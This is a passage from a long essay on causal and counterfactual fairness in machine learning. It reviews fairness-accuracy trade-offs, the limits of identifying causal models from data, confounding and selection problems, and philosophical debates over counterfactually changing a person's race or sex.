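Score = 50 + 4 × opportunities + 4 × preparation + opportunities × preparation + noise

Moving an applicant from the target group to the other group raises both opportunities and preparation by 1. Because of the product term, the gain in score is 9 + opportunities + preparation, which differs between people. Suppose two applicants from the target group both scored 51, so the committee cannot tell them apart. One has opportunities and preparation of 0, the average for the group, and would have scored 60 in the other group. The other has 1 on both but had a bad day, and would have scored 62.

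Without the product term, everybody would gain exactly 8 points. Each applicant would then have a single counterpart, and fairness would only require treating the two alike. The college could admit applicants who score at least 50 in the target group and at least 58 in the other group. These cutoffs are the group averages, so it would admit the top half of each group. This policy is counterfactually fair. No other policy dominates it, because a member with λ of about 0.2 would prefer it to every alternative.

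So whether fairness requires a lottery or permits a selective policy depends on an assumption about what would have happened to individuals, which may be impossible to check from the applicants' records. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge the exception but expect race to affect different people's scores differently, which seems right. Yet many counterfactually fair predictors, including one of those in the law-school study, rest on additive models in which race shifts everyone's score by the same amount. Such a predictor can be selective because its model is simple. A more realistic model could allow only a lottery, whereas we would expect the opposite if better models dissolved the conflict.

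### What fairness costs when each person has one counterpart

Even with a single counterpart for each person, fairness usually has a price. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, calculate it exactly for the case where the background factors U are independent of A and a person's record determines U. The best counterfactually fair predictor takes the most accurate prediction for the actual person and the most accurate prediction for the counterpart, and averages them, weighting each by the size of the group it belongs to. Its extra squared error, compared with the best unconstrained predictor, is

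Var(A) × average over U of (expected outcome with A = 1 − expected outcome with A = 0)²

Suppose half the employees are men in the invented firm where being a man adds 14 to a salary in total. The variance of A is then 0.25, and the extra error is 0.25 × 14² = 49, or a typical error of $7,000. A woman with a salary of 15 would have earned 29 as a man. The fair prediction is 22 in both cases, which is wrong by 7. More data or a better learning algorithm would not reduce this error, because the formula already assumes the best possible predictions. The error would shrink only if sex had less effect on pay.

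Generali Lince and colleagues derive a fair predictor that minimizes loss under their assumptions. It gives the same prediction to students who have equal ability and are equally strong relative to their groups, much as the selective college treats applicants of equal rank alike.

In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) remove the direct, indirect and spurious effects one at a time and measure how much the prediction error rises. Because the result depends on the order of removal, they average over all possible orders. In census data on the salaries of American government employees, removing the indirect effect of sex reduced accuracy the most. Removing the direct effect narrowed the gap between men and women the most per unit of accuracy lost. They conclude that fairness and accuracy are "almost always in tension" from a causal perspective. They note that some earlier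 studies found no such tension, but that these often used equalized odds, which a perfect predictor satisfies. A perfect predictor of salaries would still violate a ban on the effects of sex, because it would reproduce those effects.

These losses also depend on the model. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers enforced fairness by cutting links in the graphs that programs used to generate artificial data. Under the same definition of fairness, each cut reduced predictive performance about 2.5 times as much in a causal graph as in a graph that records only associations, but improved fairness by about the same amount.

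### Is the price worth paying?

Some defenders of causal fairness deny that it causes any real loss. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, propose judging predictions against a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome. Base rates are equal in that world, as they are for the replacement outcome that Kusner and colleagues proposed, so a predictor can be both fair and accurate. Leininger and colleagues adjusted simulated data and American mortgage data to approximate this world and found that fairness no longer reduced performance.

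They say one can justify the equal base rates by assuming that discrimination and biased data collection explain the whole difference between groups. Even if that is true, the simulated college is in the same position as the lender whose applicants faced prejudiced employers. If past discrimination has left some students less prepared, fewer of them will graduate, whatever would have happened in a fair world.

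Another reply is that the policies that dominated the lottery in the example above hold the two groups to different cut-offs, and somebody who thinks a college should never do this could prefer the lottery. The theorem leaves such people out because it assumes that preferences depend only on whom a policy admits. A single cut-off for all applicants would not dominate the lottery, since it would produce more graduates but admit fewer students from the target group. The objection to separate cut-offs also has legal force, since in 2023 the Supreme Court barred American colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, though a college may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life. But this reply does not help counterfactual fairness much, because the selective version of counterfactual fairness in the simulated college also needs a cut-off for each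 group.

The most direct reply is that a fairness constraint is worth keeping even when it leaves everyone worse off. Many people would likewise object to convicting an innocent person even if it prevented several crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues grant that one might favor a fair process on principle, or because it builds trust and so leads to better results later. But they complain that supporters of mathematical definitions of fairness have often not given such a justification, and they would rather have institutions state their goals and weigh them openly.

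This complaint is strongest against the lottery, which few people would defend once they saw that it ignores preparation entirely. It is weaker when the loss is small or the forbidden effect is plainly unjust. If the invented firm stopped predicting higher pay for men than for women with the same experience, its predictions would become slightly less accurate, and most people would accept that.

Several researchers have looked for a compromise. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) accepts that the five causal definitions rule out undominated policies, and proposes a measure of fairness that many such policies can satisfy. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) instead attributes the problem to what decision-makers try to maximise. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) proposes that a planner first discard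 every policy that could be improved for one group without harming another, then choose the least unfair of the rest. This rule avoids needless losses of welfare, but it puts welfare before fairness, and people who regard fairness as a constraint would reverse that order.

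## Can data settle which causal model is right?

In the simulated college, a single product term in the equation for test scores determined whether fairness required a lottery or allowed some selection. Data can rule out many causal models, but some differences between models that matter a great deal for fairness cannot be detected, however much data we collect.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) arranges causal questions in three layers, an idea it credits to Judea Pearl. The layers are *seeing* (what we observe), *doing* (what would happen if we intervened) and *imagining* (what would have happened to particular people had something been different).

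In one invented example, a quarter of patients with a disease have a natural resistance to it. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure, and no other patients do. Doctors give a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the others.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| *Seeing:* what share of patients survive? | 74% of those who took the drug, 32% of those who did not |
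| *Doing:* what share would survive if all patients got the same treatment? | 25% if everybody took the drug, 40% if nobody did |
| *Imagining:* what share of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug? | 2% |

Someone who knew only the survival rates might recommend the drug to everyone, even though that would kill more people than banning it. The doctors nevertheless chose well, because the drug would have saved hardly any of the patients who died without it.

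Fairness criteria also belong to different layers. Statistical parity, predictive parity and equalized odds belong to the seeing layer, and the average effect of a protected attribute on predictions belongs to the doing layer. Counterfactual fairness and path-specific effects belong to the imagining layer, the latter because they rest on nested counterfactuals.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the answers in one layer almost never determine all the answers in the next. For any structural causal model, some rival model produces the same observations but gives a different effect for some intervention. For almost any model, some rival also matches the results of every experiment but gives a different answer to some counterfactual question. Exceptions are possible but have zero probability, as in the theorem about dominated policies.

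If the variables in the original model are associated, the proof constructs a rival that matches its observations, in which a single hidden cause drives all the variables and none of them affects any other. To construct a rival that also matches the experiments, the proof changes how a small part of the population would respond to different interventions, while keeping the overall results of each intervention the same. This fails only in special cases, such as when Y always copies X, because experiments then show everything about how Y would have responded.

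The theorem applies even to someone who knows every frequency exactly, so larger samples do not help. Ibeling and Icard (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, using a different mathematical definition of a rare exception.

Causal inference is still possible under the theorem. Only *some* questions in the higher layer stay open, and a randomised trial still measures an average effect. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem is not a general impossibility result, because researchers can often answer a question by combining data with assumptions, such as a causal graph, when the data alone are not enough. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this need for causal assumptions is "no causes in, no causes out".

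### Two coins

Two causal models can predict the same results for every observation and experiment but imply opposite conclusions about fairness. For example, suppose a company records each employee's sex (A, 1 for men and 0 for women) and whether their manager rated them well (X, 1 for a good rating). It does not record whether the employee is reserved (U = 1) or assertive (U = 0). A and U are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

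In model 1, managers like reserved people, so X = U. In model 2, they like reserved women and assertive men, so X = U for women and X = 1 − U for men.

| Employee | Rating in model 1 | Rating in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive woman | 0 | 0 |
| Reserved woman | 1 | 1 |
| Assertive man | 0 | 1 |
| Reserved man | 1 | 0 |

In both models, women with good ratings, women with bad ratings, men with good ratings and men with bad ratings each make up a quarter of the employees. Even an experimenter who could assign people their sex could not tell the models apart, because half of each sex would get a good rating in both. Changing people's ratings directly would not help, since a person's rating does not affect their sex in either model.

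Now suppose the company promotes people according to their ratings. In model 1, a man with a good rating must be reserved, so he would also have had a good rating as a woman. In model 2 he must be assertive, so he would have had a bad rating as a woman. The same reasoning applies to every employee. The rule "use X" is therefore counterfactually fair in model 1, but in model 2 it would have treated every employee differently had their sex been different.

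The company could instead promote women with good ratings and men with bad ones. That rule is fair in model 2, because it amounts to promoting reserved people, but unfair in model 1, where the decision about each person would change if their gender were different. The only rules that are fair in both models give everyone the same chance of promotion.

Bareinboim and colleagues use a similar pair of models, adapted from Pearl, to describe a patient who took a treatment and died. One model implies that the patient would have died anyway, and the other that the patient would certainly have survived without the treatment. Both fit a trial in which the treatment had no average effect.

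When Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness, they acknowledged that evidence usually cannot refute such equations, "even if interventional data for all variables is available", because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. They say that once a model has passed every available test, we should treat what remains as conjecture and be ready to revise it if somebody measures a previously hidden variable.

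### Hidden common causes

The company's problem arises even with perfect experiments. But nobody can randomise sex or race, so researchers usually work from observations, which leaves them also uncertain about the effects of interventions. They try to address this through *identification*, showing that a causal quantity can be computed from the available data and the stated assumptions. The assumption that most often fails is that there is no *unmeasured confounding*, where an unrecorded common cause of two variables distorts estimates of the effect of one on the other.

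The invented firm with the $14,000 pay gap shows what can go wrong. Everybody accepted its equations, Salary = 2A + 3M and M = 4A + noise, where M is years of experience. Suppose instead that an analyst had estimated them from the firm's records. The noise might be an unrecorded trait N, such as ambition, which keeps people in work and also leads them to ask for more money. The true equations could then be:

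- M = 4A + N
- Salary = 6A + 2M + N

Since N = M − 4A, the salary is still 2A + 3M. The records are identical, but the direct effect of being a man is now 6 instead of 2, and the effect through experience is 8 instead of 12. If experience is a fair route, the firm owes women $6,000 a year rather than $2,000. The records would even fit a direct effect of zero, if N lengthened people's experience but slightly lowered their pay.

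The total effect is 14 in each case, because no hidden factor influences both sex and salary. Confounding between experience and pay can therefore change a path-specific verdict here, but not one based on the total effect. An experiment could in principle show which model is right, since giving someone an extra year of experience would raise their salary by 2 rather than 3.

When no experiment is possible, researchers can use *sensitivity analysis*, which dates back at least to the debate over smoking and lung cancer. They assume a hidden cause of a certain strength, recompute the effect, and repeat for a range of strengths. In the pay example, if each unit of N adds k to a salary directly, the direct effect is 2 + 4k. An expert then has to judge which values of k are plausible, because the records fit all of them equally well.

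In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019), Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues applied this idea to the law-school data. They built a predictor that is counterfactually fair if the error terms of earlier grades and LSAT scores are independent. They then assumed that an unrecorded factor correlates these error terms, generated counterfactual students from the altered model, and measured unfairness as the average squared change in the predictions. Unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. They suspect that a slight misfit of the model caused the first rise and that numerical problems caused the second.

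A second test used a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service to predict people's health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation, with race as the protected attribute. An algorithm searched for the combination of correlations that would reduce fairness the most, and the results had a similar pattern.

In both tests, the fair predictor's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one with access to race and one without. This result is only partly reassuring, because Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness differently, as the distance between their predictions and the fair predictor's. They also let hidden factors link the features to one another but not to race, so the test excludes a factor like family wealth, which is associated with race and can affect a child's grades. The test also excludes model 2 of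 the company, because the method assumes that each feature is the sum of a predictable part and an error term.

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023), by Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, later broadened the approach by developing a sensitivity analysis for causal fairness that uses neural networks.

An auditor who gives up causal criteria and reports only error rates still assumes something about how the data came about. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) tested the most common statistical criteria with three kinds of classifier on 14 standard datasets. They found that even minor flaws, such as errors in measurement, could change an assessment of fairness.

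### People who never entered the data

Who appears in a dataset can also depend on the protected attribute, and this can make common causal models demonstrably wrong. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) start from the usual assumption that people's background factors are independent of the protected attribute. For law-school applicants, this implies that if the men who applied had been born female, all of them would still have gone to college, taken the LSAT and applied, and as a group they would have looked just like the women who actually applied.

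That is hard to believe of a society that discourages women from studying law, and even harder to believe of the 1950s. Disability raises a similar problem. Someone who applies despite a disability that halves their working hours is probably exceptional, but such a model assumes they would have been an average applicant without the disability.

Fawkes and colleagues turn this doubt into a test for the case of sex. They assume that sex is close to random in the whole population, and ask whether it can still be independent of the background factors among the people who enter a dataset. They show that it can only if each person's chance of being included, relative to the average for their sex, would have been the same had they belonged to the other sex.

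The Adult dataset, which researchers often use to test fairness methods, fails this requirement. It contains 48,842 people from 1994 US census data, and includes everyone in the source data who worked at least some hours, earned more than $100 a year and met a few similar conditions. The average man was about 2.1 times as likely to be included as the average woman. A woman who met the conditions was certain to be included. To satisfy the requirement, her chance of inclusion had she been a man would have to be 2.1 times as high, or about 210%, which is impossible.

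Therefore, no model with independent background factors can get the counterfactuals in this dataset right, whatever its equations. The test can only reject such models, so a dataset that passes may still have the same problem. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that a predictor built on such a model guarantees statistical parity within the dataset and has no further causal meaning. They add that the problem undermines path-specific methods, including Nabi and Shpitser's experiment on the Adult data. Information about the people left out could help, but few datasets include it.

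### Can an algorithm find the causal graph?

*Causal discovery* algorithms are designed to infer a causal graph from data. Some patterns in the data reveal the direction of an arrow. In the gas grill, the gas level and the igniter are independent, but if the gas is on and there is no flame, the igniter must be off. Two independent variables that become associated once a third is known have a common effect.

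Other patterns fit several graphs. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two chains that run in opposite directions. Suppose Z copies X and Y copies Z, each with a 10% chance of error. Setting X to 1 then makes Y equal 1 in 82% of cases. If instead Z copies Y and X copies Z, the observed frequencies are identical, but setting X to 1 leaves Y equal to 1 in 50% of cases.

Background knowledge can sometimes help when several causal graphs fit the data. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, start from all the graphs that fit and sort the features into those that the protected attribute definitely affects, possibly affects, and definitely does not affect. If analysts also know that nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute, they can choose features for a fair predictor as if they knew the full graph. The method assumes no hidden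 common causes and no selection of the kind found in the Adult data. It identifies which features to use, but not the equations that many fair predictors need.

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran three well-known discovery algorithms on the Adult data, looking for routes from race, sex, age and marital status to income:

- The PC algorithm found a direct route from sex to income and several indirect ones, through variables such as marital status and working hours.
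- GES drew a much sparser graph. It kept a route from sex to income but found none from race.
- FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, found only one route whose direction it could fully determine, from marital status to income.

No route appeared in all three graphs. An auditor who ran only GES might report that race does not affect income, while one who ran only FCI could not even conclude that sex does. Zanna and colleagues do not regard the three graphs as equally plausible, and an analyst who used more background knowledge could probably rule some of them out. Zanna and colleagues also cite Nagesh and colleagues (2026), who compared discovery algorithms in healthcare and found that the choice of graph can affect the results of a path-specific fairness analysis.

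### Working without a single agreed model

One response is to report *bounds*, the range of answers that fit the data. Suppose an experiment showed that 90% of employees would get a good rating as men and 50% as women. The rates differ by 40 points, so at least 40% of employees would be rated differently as the other sex. At most 60% would be, because only the 50% who would get a bad rating as women could do better as men, and only the 10% who would get a bad rating as men could do better as women. So the ratings are unfair to a large share of people whichever model is right.

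In the two-coin example, where both rates are 50%, the same reasoning gives a range from 0% to 100%. Experiments can therefore show that a rule violates counterfactual fairness, but can rarely show that the rule satisfies it.

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) compute such ranges from observational data. Their method finds the graphs that fit the data, discards those that contradict what experts know, and samples many models for each remaining graph. On the COMPAS data, they found that changing race to African-American had a positive spurious effect on the score, and that moving from young to old had a negative direct effect. Plečko and Bareinboim found a direct effect of race using a single graph. The bounds avoid some of the assumptions behind such a result, but someone still has to decide which graphs to discard.

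In 2017, Russell and colleagues proposed another response, which is to make a predictor fair in several models at once. Because exact fairness in every model may be too demanding, they allow small differences between actual and counterfactual predictions. In the two-coin example, suppose the company lets a person's chance of promotion change by up to 5 percentage points in either model. Any two employees' chances can then differ by at most 10 points, so the ratings have little influence. Requiring fairness in more models makes a predictor less useful, and the data do not determine which models to include or how much change to tolerate.

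A decision-maker could also ask several experts for causal graphs and combine them, but a simple vote may not produce a usable graph. Suppose one expert believes that X causes Y and Y causes Z, another that Y causes Z and Z causes X, and a third that Z causes X and X causes Y. Each arrow has a majority, but together the arrows form a circle. *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018) builds on a more general theorem by Bradley, Dietrich and List. With three or more variables, no voting rule can at once accept every possible set of graphs, always avoid circles, judge each arrow separately without favouring its presence or absence, and avoid simply adopting one expert's graph.

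Zennaro and Ivanovska accept some bias in how they treat the arrows, and show that the result also depends on the order of the steps. In their example, two professors, Alice and Bob, draw graphs for selecting doctoral students. Both think that gender affects work experience. Alice also thinks that it affects a student's choice of department, and through that the final mark. If the head of department first removes every feature that either professor believes gender affects, and then combines the graphs, only the cover letter remains. If the head first keeps only the arrows on which both agree, and then removes the features that gender affects, the department and the final mark remain as well, so the same opinions lead to a different admissions policy.

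Some researchers, including Valério and colleagues, instead include uncertainty about the causal model in their verdict on fairness. Su and colleagues (2026) also study counterfactual fairness when the causal graph is imperfect.

To get this information to the people who act on an audit, Zanna and colleagues propose *Causal Cards*, short documents that record the claim, the causal models considered, the main assumptions and omissions, how far the finding varies between models, how well supported it is, and what the institution did in response. On their card for the Adult data, they rate the evidence as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved". An auditor could use the card to say that a particular analysis found no route from race to income, but not that race has no effect. They have not tested whether such cards change anyone's decisions, and a card cannot identify the right model.

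### Which disagreements could better data end?

More evidence can reduce much of the uncertainty. Experiments, or knowledge of which event came first, can settle the direction of an arrow. Researchers can measure a suspected common cause, such as ambition in the pay example, and collect data on people missing from a sample. If two people disagree about a firm's fairness only because they disagree about such facts, better data could dissolve their conflict.

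Claims about what would have happened to an individual are harder to settle. The company could record whether its employees are reserved or assertive to learn whether managers like assertive men. But this shows how a man would have fared as a woman only if his manner would have been the same. It might have been different, even if reserved people are equally common among men and women. Testing that would require another counterfactual about him, and most of what a company can measure about a person develops after birth, so their sex may have influenced it. At some point the analyst has to assume that a trait would have stayed the same.

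Such an assumption may still be reasonable. Knowledge of how managers form their opinions could make model 2 far more believable than model 1, or the reverse. But this is a judgment about plausibility, and two people can disagree about it without either misreading the data. Some critics, including the statistician Philip Dawid, have questioned whether such claims are meaningful.

Zanna and colleagues conclude that causal fairness "relocates rather than removes normative judgment". Analysts have to decide which mechanisms to include, how to interpret each variable, which routes are permissible and which rival models to take seriously. The conclusion seems right about permissible routes, because facts about causes can't determine which routes are permissible. It fits less well with the direction of an arrow or the strength of a hidden cause, which are factual matters even when nobody has the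 data to settle them.

The two-coin case lies between these. Models 1 and 2 differ on what would have happened, so choosing between them is not simply a choice of values. Yet the company has to act without evidence that shows which model to use. An employee may say that the company should have to rule out model 2 before it relies on the ratings, and the company may reply that nobody should accuse it of discrimination without evidence. They disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, and their answers depend partly on which mistake they consider worse. Zanna and colleagues warn that institutions may play down uncertainty when they want to approve a system, and emphasise it when they want to put off correcting one.

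## What is being changed when a person's race or sex is imagined otherwise?

People who dispute which causal model is right assume that everybody knows what the counterfactual means. The meaning was clear in the test-score example, where A was a number that we changed from 1 to 0. It is much less clear with a real applicant. We might imagine that she had been born male, that she had sent in the same application under a man's name, or that the interviewer had mistaken her for a man. These changes would affect different parts of her application, yet in a causal model we can write all of them as the same change in A.

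### Can something be a cause if nobody can change it?

The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that only "things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments" can be causes. He and his fellow statistician Donald Rubin summarized this as "No causation without manipulation". A drug qualifies because a researcher can give or withhold it, but race seems not to, because no researcher can assign it. If that is right, there is no such thing as an effect of race on admission, so a rule against that effect would not prohibit any admission decision.

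Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for many more specific interventions. Each might be possible alone, even if nobody could carry them all out at once. One is putting a different name on a job application, which changes how an employer perceives the applicant's race.

Practical obstacles to running an experiment are a weak reason to deny that something is a cause. As Weinberger points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023), no ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, but we know what such an experiment would look like. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a leading critic of causal models of discrimination, agrees that the debate should not be about practical limits. Her article *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) is named after the comedian, who passed as a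 white man in a television sketch.

Weinberger thinks the important question is whether we can make sense of race varying while a person's other characteristics stay the same. Often the problem is that too many interventions would count as changing someone's race. We could imagine changing a job candidate's genes before birth, but the candidate would then have led a different life and might never have applied, so this wouldn't help us determine whether an employer discriminated last week.

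The shorthand is therefore harmless only if the interventions it covers would give the same answer. Jessica, in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, quotes an example from the philosopher Lily Hu in which they do not. Jamal is a black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly black high school, and an employer has not called him back. To find out whether this was fair, we ask what would have happened to his white counterpart, Greg. There are at least three candidates:

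- Greg attends the same school and has the same average, 3.7.
- Greg attends the same school and has an average of 3.9, because white students there get higher grades.
- Greg attends a mostly white school nearby and has an average of 3.82, which reflects the nationwide gap in grades.

If the employer calls back everyone with an average of at least 3.8, Jamal's treatment was fair compared with the Greg who has a 3.7, but unfair compared with the other two Gregs.

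### When the supposed effects are part of the category

Choosing one intervention and stating it clearly would resolve this difficulty, but it would not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020). In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, they argue that many of the things a causal graph shows as effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status.

A causal arrow joins two separate things. Causal models also assume *modularity*, which means that we can change one mechanism without changing the others. The gas grill satisfies this assumption, because lighting a fire by hand does not change how the knob controls the gas.

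Religion does not seem to work like that. Suppose we want to graph how being Catholic affects whether somebody gets a job. We could draw arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and believing that the Pope is infallible, or draw them the other way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think both graphs are wrong, because these practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is. They compare this to a water molecule. The hydrogen atoms do not cause the water, and if we take one away, what remains is no longer water. Similarly, if all Catholics gave up Mass and went to a synagogue on Saturdays, "Catholic" would mean something else, and we could not assume that being Catholic would still affect hiring the same way.

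The arrows between "Catholic" and its practices should therefore be removed. That leaves one item, made up of the practices and beliefs, with an arrow from the whole to the outcome. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would add a separate *constitutive diagram* to show what the category consists of.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the same reasoning to Berkeley. The usual graph has one route from sex directly to admission and another through choice of department. But they say mathematics is "a male-y thing" in our society, in that more men apply to study it and people associate it with men. If this is part of what it means to be a man or a woman, the arrow from sex to department must be removed, and the effect of sex can't be divided into direct and indirect effects. In the invented firm, someone who regards interrupted careers as part of women's social position would likewise refuse to split the $14,000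 pay gap into $2,000 for sex and $12,000 for experience. That person would still have to say how much of the gap is unfair, because Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not claim that every decision that responds to sex is wrongful.

Their main argument uses the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it is not wrong in the way sex discrimination is. It would be if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as suited to other work. So a direct effect of sex is objectionable because of the same facts that the graph shows separately as indirect effects.

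The argument seems right about why we protect sex and not earlobes, but it is less convincing as a reason to stop asking what would have happened to a particular applicant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we can easily imagine a Catholic who never goes to Mass. Similarly, one woman's application to a different department would not change what mathematics means to everybody else. The argument is stronger against counterfactuals that change all women's choices at once, such as one in which women apply to departments in the same pattern as men, because an admissions committee in that world might well see women differently.

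Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by elimination. They consider the claim that a university would have admitted Nora had she not been Latina, and ask which account of race could make sense of it:

- Sceptics hold that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change.
- Constructivists hold that history and power created races. On the version that Kasirzadeh and Smart discuss, the concept is worth keeping for the purpose of fighting injustice, so we cannot vary a person's race in isolation from that purpose.
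- Biological essentialists treat race as an inherited physical trait, which we could imagine changing alone. But this account is scientifically outdated.

They conclude that counterfactual fairness may depend on the one account few researchers would defend. They also reject the reply about perceived race, because people who disagree about what race is will also disagree about what it means to perceive it.

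### Can a causal model represent a social category?

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept that race is socially constructed but deny that this rules out causal models. In their view, the mistake is to put race in the same graph as the more detailed facts that make it up. They use one graph for race and another for those facts, and link the two with an *alignment*, a rule specifying which facts amount to which race.

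They explain this with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, it does so both because the object is crimson and because it is red. Redness is still a cause even though nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade. Similarly, we change race by changing some of the facts that make it up, and race causes an outcome if such a change alters the outcome.

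The two graphs fit together only if our choice among the detailed changes makes little or no difference. The bird has to peck at scarlet objects as readily as at crimson ones. We can test this condition with data. If employers respond very differently to two names that both count as signs of being black, then "the effect of race" on these employers is not one quantity, and we have to say which name we mean.

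We cannot so easily use data to decide what to put into the alignment. If being a man at the invented firm includes having had an uninterrupted career, we have to change recorded sex and experience together, and the effect on pay is 14. If it does not, we can hold experience fixed, and the effect is 2. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that their method still requires such normative judgements. The method does answer the claim that causal models cannot represent discrimination at all, but two people who disagreed about the firm's pay gap could now disagree about the alignment.

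### Changing what the decision-maker sees

Another response is to intervene on the decision-maker rather than the applicant. In 2011 James Greiner and Donald Rubin, one of the two statisticians behind the slogan about manipulation, proposed studying the effect of *perceived* race, starting when the decision-maker first perceives it. Only what comes after that moment may change, so an applicant's schooling is already fixed when an employer opens the application.

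Rahmattalabi and Xiang build their causal fairness criteria on this idea, and their study of traffic stops in New Orleans shows how much the choice of moment matters. They used records of vehicle stops of black and white drivers after 2017 and estimated how often the police would have arrested drivers if officers had perceived them all as black, and if officers had perceived them all as white. They did this for two different moments:

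| When perceived race changes | What stays the same | What may change | Extra arrests if perceived as black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision to search | Time, place and other details of the stop | Search, what it turns up, arrest | 8.2 percentage points |
| Before the decision to arrest | The same details, and the search and its result | Arrest | 3.9 percentage points |

At the earlier moment, being perceived as black also raised the chance of a search by 5.5 points and the chance that officers found contraband by 1.5 points. At the later moment, the analysis compares drivers with the same search history. So if an officer searches a driver because of race and then arrests the driver for what the search found, the arrest no longer counts as an effect of race.

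Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. The 3.9 is the right figure for judging whether officers treat black and white drivers alike once a search is over, and the 8.2 is the right one for judging police conduct from the search onwards. Neither covers the decision to stop the car.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang's estimates also depend on the assumption that black and white drivers in the same recorded circumstances don't differ in any unrecorded way that affects arrests. They depend, too, on officers perceiving drivers' race as the records state it and treating all black drivers alike, whatever their skin tone. Rahmattalabi and Xiang had to discard 21% of the data because some combinations of circumstances included drivers of only one race.

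They point out that choosing a later moment makes hidden differences less of a worry, because more of the recorded facts are already fixed and the analyst can adjust for them. But it also hides any earlier discrimination. When they made the interviewers in their simulated hiring process increasingly biased against women, the effect estimated from after the interview hardly changed.

### What does a perception of race contain?

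Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that perceived race is no easier to isolate than race itself. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where an anthropologist shows people a woman who waves a small stick and moves her lips. In one version she has warts and a pointed hat, and in the other she has neither. Her movements are identical, but the audience sees a witch casting a spell in the first and a lady talking to herself in the second. The anthropologist cannot claim to have changed only whether the audience thinks she is a witch, because this belief also changes what they think she is doing.

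In their real example, a prosecutor reads the files of two people with no earlier arrests, one black and one white. If the prosecutor knows that the police arrest black people more often, the clean record is more surprising in the black person's file and may count for more. Giving both people the same record therefore makes them differ in how surprising that record is. The same happens if both are arrested in a mostly black neighbourhood where the prosecutor would not expect a white suspect.

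Suppose a study finds that, among people with the same number of earlier arrests, prosecutors charge white people more often than black people. Whether this is discrimination against white people depends on whether prosecutors should account for black people's higher risk of arrest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept many of the conclusions of such studies, but they want researchers to state what they think a perception of race includes, which psychologists can test, and what they think equal treatment requires, which is a moral question.

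Weinberger had already offered a partial answer in defence of résumé experiments. Weinberger argues that the researcher changes a *signal* of race and can learn something from the result without a complete theory of race. If two résumés differ only in the name, and the names differ mainly in what an employer would infer from them about race, a gap in callbacks is evidence of racial discrimination. This seems right for clear cases. But Weinberger grants that whether something counts as a signal of race depends partly on sociological and normative questions, so the disagreement with Hu and Kohler-Hausmann is smaller than it first appears.

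Weinberger also objects to replacing race with perceived race throughout a causal model. If past discrimination gave a candidate a worse education, the present employer's perception of their race did not cause it. A model that includes race only as this employer perceives it cannot represent the earlier harm.

### Swapping names in front of a language model

In the best-known résumé experiment, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) notes that nobody runs this experiment with the names Katie and Claire. Researchers choose Greg and Jamal because of what these names mean in American society.

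Auditors now test language models in much the same way. They change a name, a pronoun or a stated race in a text, leave the rest alone, and compare the answers. A model is in one respect easier to study than an employer, because an auditor can run the same application through it under both names, as many times as necessary, and observe both outcomes. The auditor then doesn't need structural equations to answer the counterfactual question about the name.

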